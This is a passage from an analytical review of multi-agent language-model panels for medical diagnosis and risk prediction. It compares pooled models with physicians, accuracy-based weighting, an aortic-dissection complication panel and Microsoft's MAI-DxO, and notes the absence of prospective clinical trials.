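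Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models pooled did better than 85% of physicians on the cases that each physician had solved. Adding one physician still improved every model's results, and adding physicians improved the pool of all five models. Mixed groups beat all-human groups of the same size when the model that replaced a physician was one of the two best. Pooling models without physicians was less useful, because it clearly improved the list of five diagnoses but its first choice was only about as accurate as the best model's.

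The explanation is that physicians and models miss different cases. The best model left the right diagnosis off its list in 34% of cases, and individual physicians did so in 49%. Physicians had listed the right diagnosis in about 30% of the cases that this model missed, often in first place, so both missed it in about 24% of all cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss it in 17%, so the errors are correlated, but only at about 0.3. Coburn and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.65 between agents that shared a backbone model and had different roles. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, but a physician's errors seem far more independent of a model's than those of a second agent with a different role prompt. Different models also gave the same wrong first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did.

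The gain from adding a physician was smallest for the best model. Current models are much stronger than these five, so a physician's vote would probably add less today. Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit for clinical practice, because the platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value and may leave out both the most ordinary and the most difficult ones. Since they combined stored answers, their study can't show whether seeing the pooled list improves a doctor's decision. For future work, they suggest a cheaper arrangement in which a hospital asks another physician only if the first is unsure or disagrees with the pooled models.

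### Weights earned on past cases

Zöller and colleagues set the weights by measured accuracy. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each past case with a known answer, a source in a group of n gains

s · (n − S) / n,

where s is its own score on that case and S is the sum of everyone's scores. If the score is 1 for listing the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, a source that is the only correct one in a group of three gains 2/3. If two are right, each gains 1/3. If all three are right, nobody gains anything, so the weights depend mostly on cases that separate the sources. The researchers learned the weights on a fifth of the cases, tested them on the other four fifths, and repeated this with different splits.

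This rule separates sources much more than MedCollab's penalties do. If three independent sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong source gains an average of 0.24 in weight per case and each weak one gains 0.10. After 400 cases their expected weights are 97, 41 and 41, so the strong source outvotes the other two together, as it would with the optimal weights from voting theory.

More importantly, the two kinds of weight measure different things. Weights from past cases are based on known answers, so a fluent argument for the wrong disease can't raise them, though it can raise weights based on MedCollab's verifier. But weights from past cases don't depend on the present patient, so a source with a good record keeps its influence even when its reasoning on this case is nonsense, which a verifier is meant to catch. A panel could use both kinds of weight, but Zöller and colleagues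 didn't test a verifier.

The evidence for weighting in these studies is also modest. Learned weights beat equal weights in most comparisons, but pooled models and mixed groups generally beat individual physicians and models even with equal weights, so most of the benefit came from who was in the group.

Many physicians on the platform had solved only a few cases, so Zöller and colleagues gave all of them one shared weight, which means good and poor doctors count equally. Agents on one backbone model could build up long records quickly, but the records would probably be too similar to justify different weights.

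### A simulated team for aortic surgery

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, tested a panel on hospital patients with acute type A aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the main artery close to the heart. Surgeons have to repair it urgently, and afterwards some patients have a stroke or bleeding in the brain, become paralysed in the legs or fall into a coma. The panel estimates the probability of such a complication rather than making a diagnosis, since doctors have already diagnosed the dissection and operated. The study is relevant here because it compares a panel with a single agent on the same patients and with the same information.

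All the patients came from West China Hospital in Chengdu. The researchers had records of 763 patients treated between January 2020 and June 2024, and set aside 230 of them for testing. They then enrolled 120 new patients up to June 2025. Complications occurred in 13.0% of the earlier patients and 15.8% of the new ones.

The panel has a cardiovascular surgeon, an anaesthesiologist and a neurologist, all running on the same backbone model, and a supervisor agent that leads the discussion. Each specialist gives a probability with reasons. The discussion ends when the highest and lowest probabilities are within 0.1 of each other, or after 17 rounds. The supervisor then reports the average. The baseline is the surgeon agent working alone.

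Both the panel and the single agent ran with and without background statistics. These statistics came from the 533 remaining earlier patients and showed how each measurement was distributed in people with and without complications, and whether the difference was statistically significant. The table gives the AUROC for each set-up.

| Backbone model and test patients | Single agent | Panel | Single agent with statistics | Panel with statistics |
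|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 230 earlier patients | 70.3 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 230 earlier patients | 65.3 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5, 120 new patients | 71.7 | 75.3 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 120 new patients | 66.2 | 73.7 | 81.5 | 80.1 |

The panel scored higher than the matching single agent in seven of the eight comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The panel may well be slightly better, but the test had little chance of detecting a small gain because only 30 of the 230 earlier patients and 19 of the 120 new ones had complications.

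The background statistics helped more than the panel did, raising the single agent's AUROC by 11 points on average. The panel raised AUROC by 7 points when the agents had no statistics and by 2 when they had them. A developer with a limited budget would do better to give one agent the statistics than to add two more agents and a supervisor agent. A conventional statistical model, a random forest trained on the same 533 patients, scored 78.6 on the earlier test patients. With a shorter list of 15 measurements it scored 83.1, compared with 81.2 for the best language-model panel on the same list.

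The agents failed to reach consensus in only 3 of 1,400 discussions. After 17 rounds, they still disagreed in 2 of the 230 cases with GPT-5 and the statistics, and in 1 of the 120 new cases with DeepSeek-V3 and the statistics. But the agents probably started close to agreement. When the researchers ran GPT-5 five times on the same patient, the highest and lowest probabilities differed by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average, about half the largest gap that counts as consensus.

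Agreement did not make the predictions reliable either. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the best panel caught 24 of the 30 patients with complications and raised 26 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings were wrong. These figures probably overstate the panel's performance, because the researchers used the same patients to choose the cut-off.

Larger gains on patient records tend to come from systems that include more than a panel. *PHO-Agents* (Shi, Shugg and colleagues, 2026) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients with kidney injury. It scored 90.2 on a measure of how well a system picks out the patients who die, while the best single agent scored 56.5. However, the system includes a conventional model trained on such records. The agents see that model's prediction, and a further step combines their output with it, so the 34-point gap can't be credited to the discussion.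 MedCollab's 4.3-point gain in diagnosis on MIMIC-IV is a more realistic guide to what a panel might add.

### MAI-DxO and 304 published cases

The best-known comparison between a panel and physicians concerns MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system in which one model plays five medical personas. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* tests it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. Another model, which has the full article, answers. If the article doesn't mention a test, that model invents a plausible result, because a reply of "not available" would reveal that the panel was on the wrong track. The cost of the tests is estimated from a price list, and each visit for questions costs $300.

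Each persona has one job. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. This makes it the persona most like a verifier, but it doesn't give the personas weights.

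The table gives results with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The physicians' figures cover only the 56 newest cases, which the developers had reserved for a final test.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels, with another choosing the answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |
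| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

The unbudgeted panel scored 3.3 points higher than o3, a difference of about ten cases that was not statistically significant. The 85.5% result was a significant improvement, but it came from several complete runs and was compared with a single run of o3. As with MedAgents and self-consistency, part of that gain may come from the extra attempts. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across all models tested was 11 points.

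The cost saving is much clearer. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisoning inside the hospital in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

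It is uncertain how much of this depends on having a panel. The prompt for o3 alone was a few lines of instructions to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. The personas' instructions are to track probabilities, look for contrary evidence and prefer cheap tests. A single agent could follow all of those instructions, but the developers don't report results for one that did.

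The 21 physicians came from the US and the UK and had a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source, partly because the published cases are online. In a clinic, they would look things up and refer many such patients to specialists. The developers acknowledge this difference. They also acknowledge that none of the cases involves a healthy patient, so the test can't measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

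### The 2026 results and the missing trial

In a later version of the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the 304 cases correctly. This version also let some physicians use textbooks and web searches. They were right in 36% of cases, compared with 22% for physicians without references, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24. References closed less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and MAI-DxO. The article also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases this hard.

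The *Science* paper adds a set of emergency department cases, which are closer to everyday medicine than the journal's puzzles. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and physicians 47%, but the panel itself may have contributed little to that lead. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the system's gains are limited in emergencies. Single models already diagnose such patients well. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another *Science* study, which included real cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI reasoning model without a panel matched and often outperformed the doctors.

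All of these tests used written cases or past records. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. The nearest thing to prospective evidence, in which researchers follow patients from the start, comes from the 120 newly enrolled patients in Chengdu. But that study measured the accuracy of its predictions and did not test whether patients did better when doctors acted on them.

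A non-exhaustive search found no prospective trial of an agent panel in patient care. *Agentic AI in medicine*, a broader review of 557 studies published up to July 2026, found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small expert evaluations, and called for prospective validation in real clinical work.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) turns MIMIC-IV records of emergency patients with chest pain into a test in which each examination a system requests has a cost. The test measures accuracy, cost and how often a system misses a dangerous condition. It accepts any design of agent, so developers could test a panel and its backbone model on the same patients.

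Microsoft has arranged a study of MAI-DxO with Beth Israel, though news reports disagree on whether it has begun. Begeek reports that the study will compare the system's recommendations with those of physicians. This comparison could show whether the system is useful in a hospital, but showing that the panel is responsible for any benefit would also require running the backbone model alone on the same patients, with equally careful instructions.
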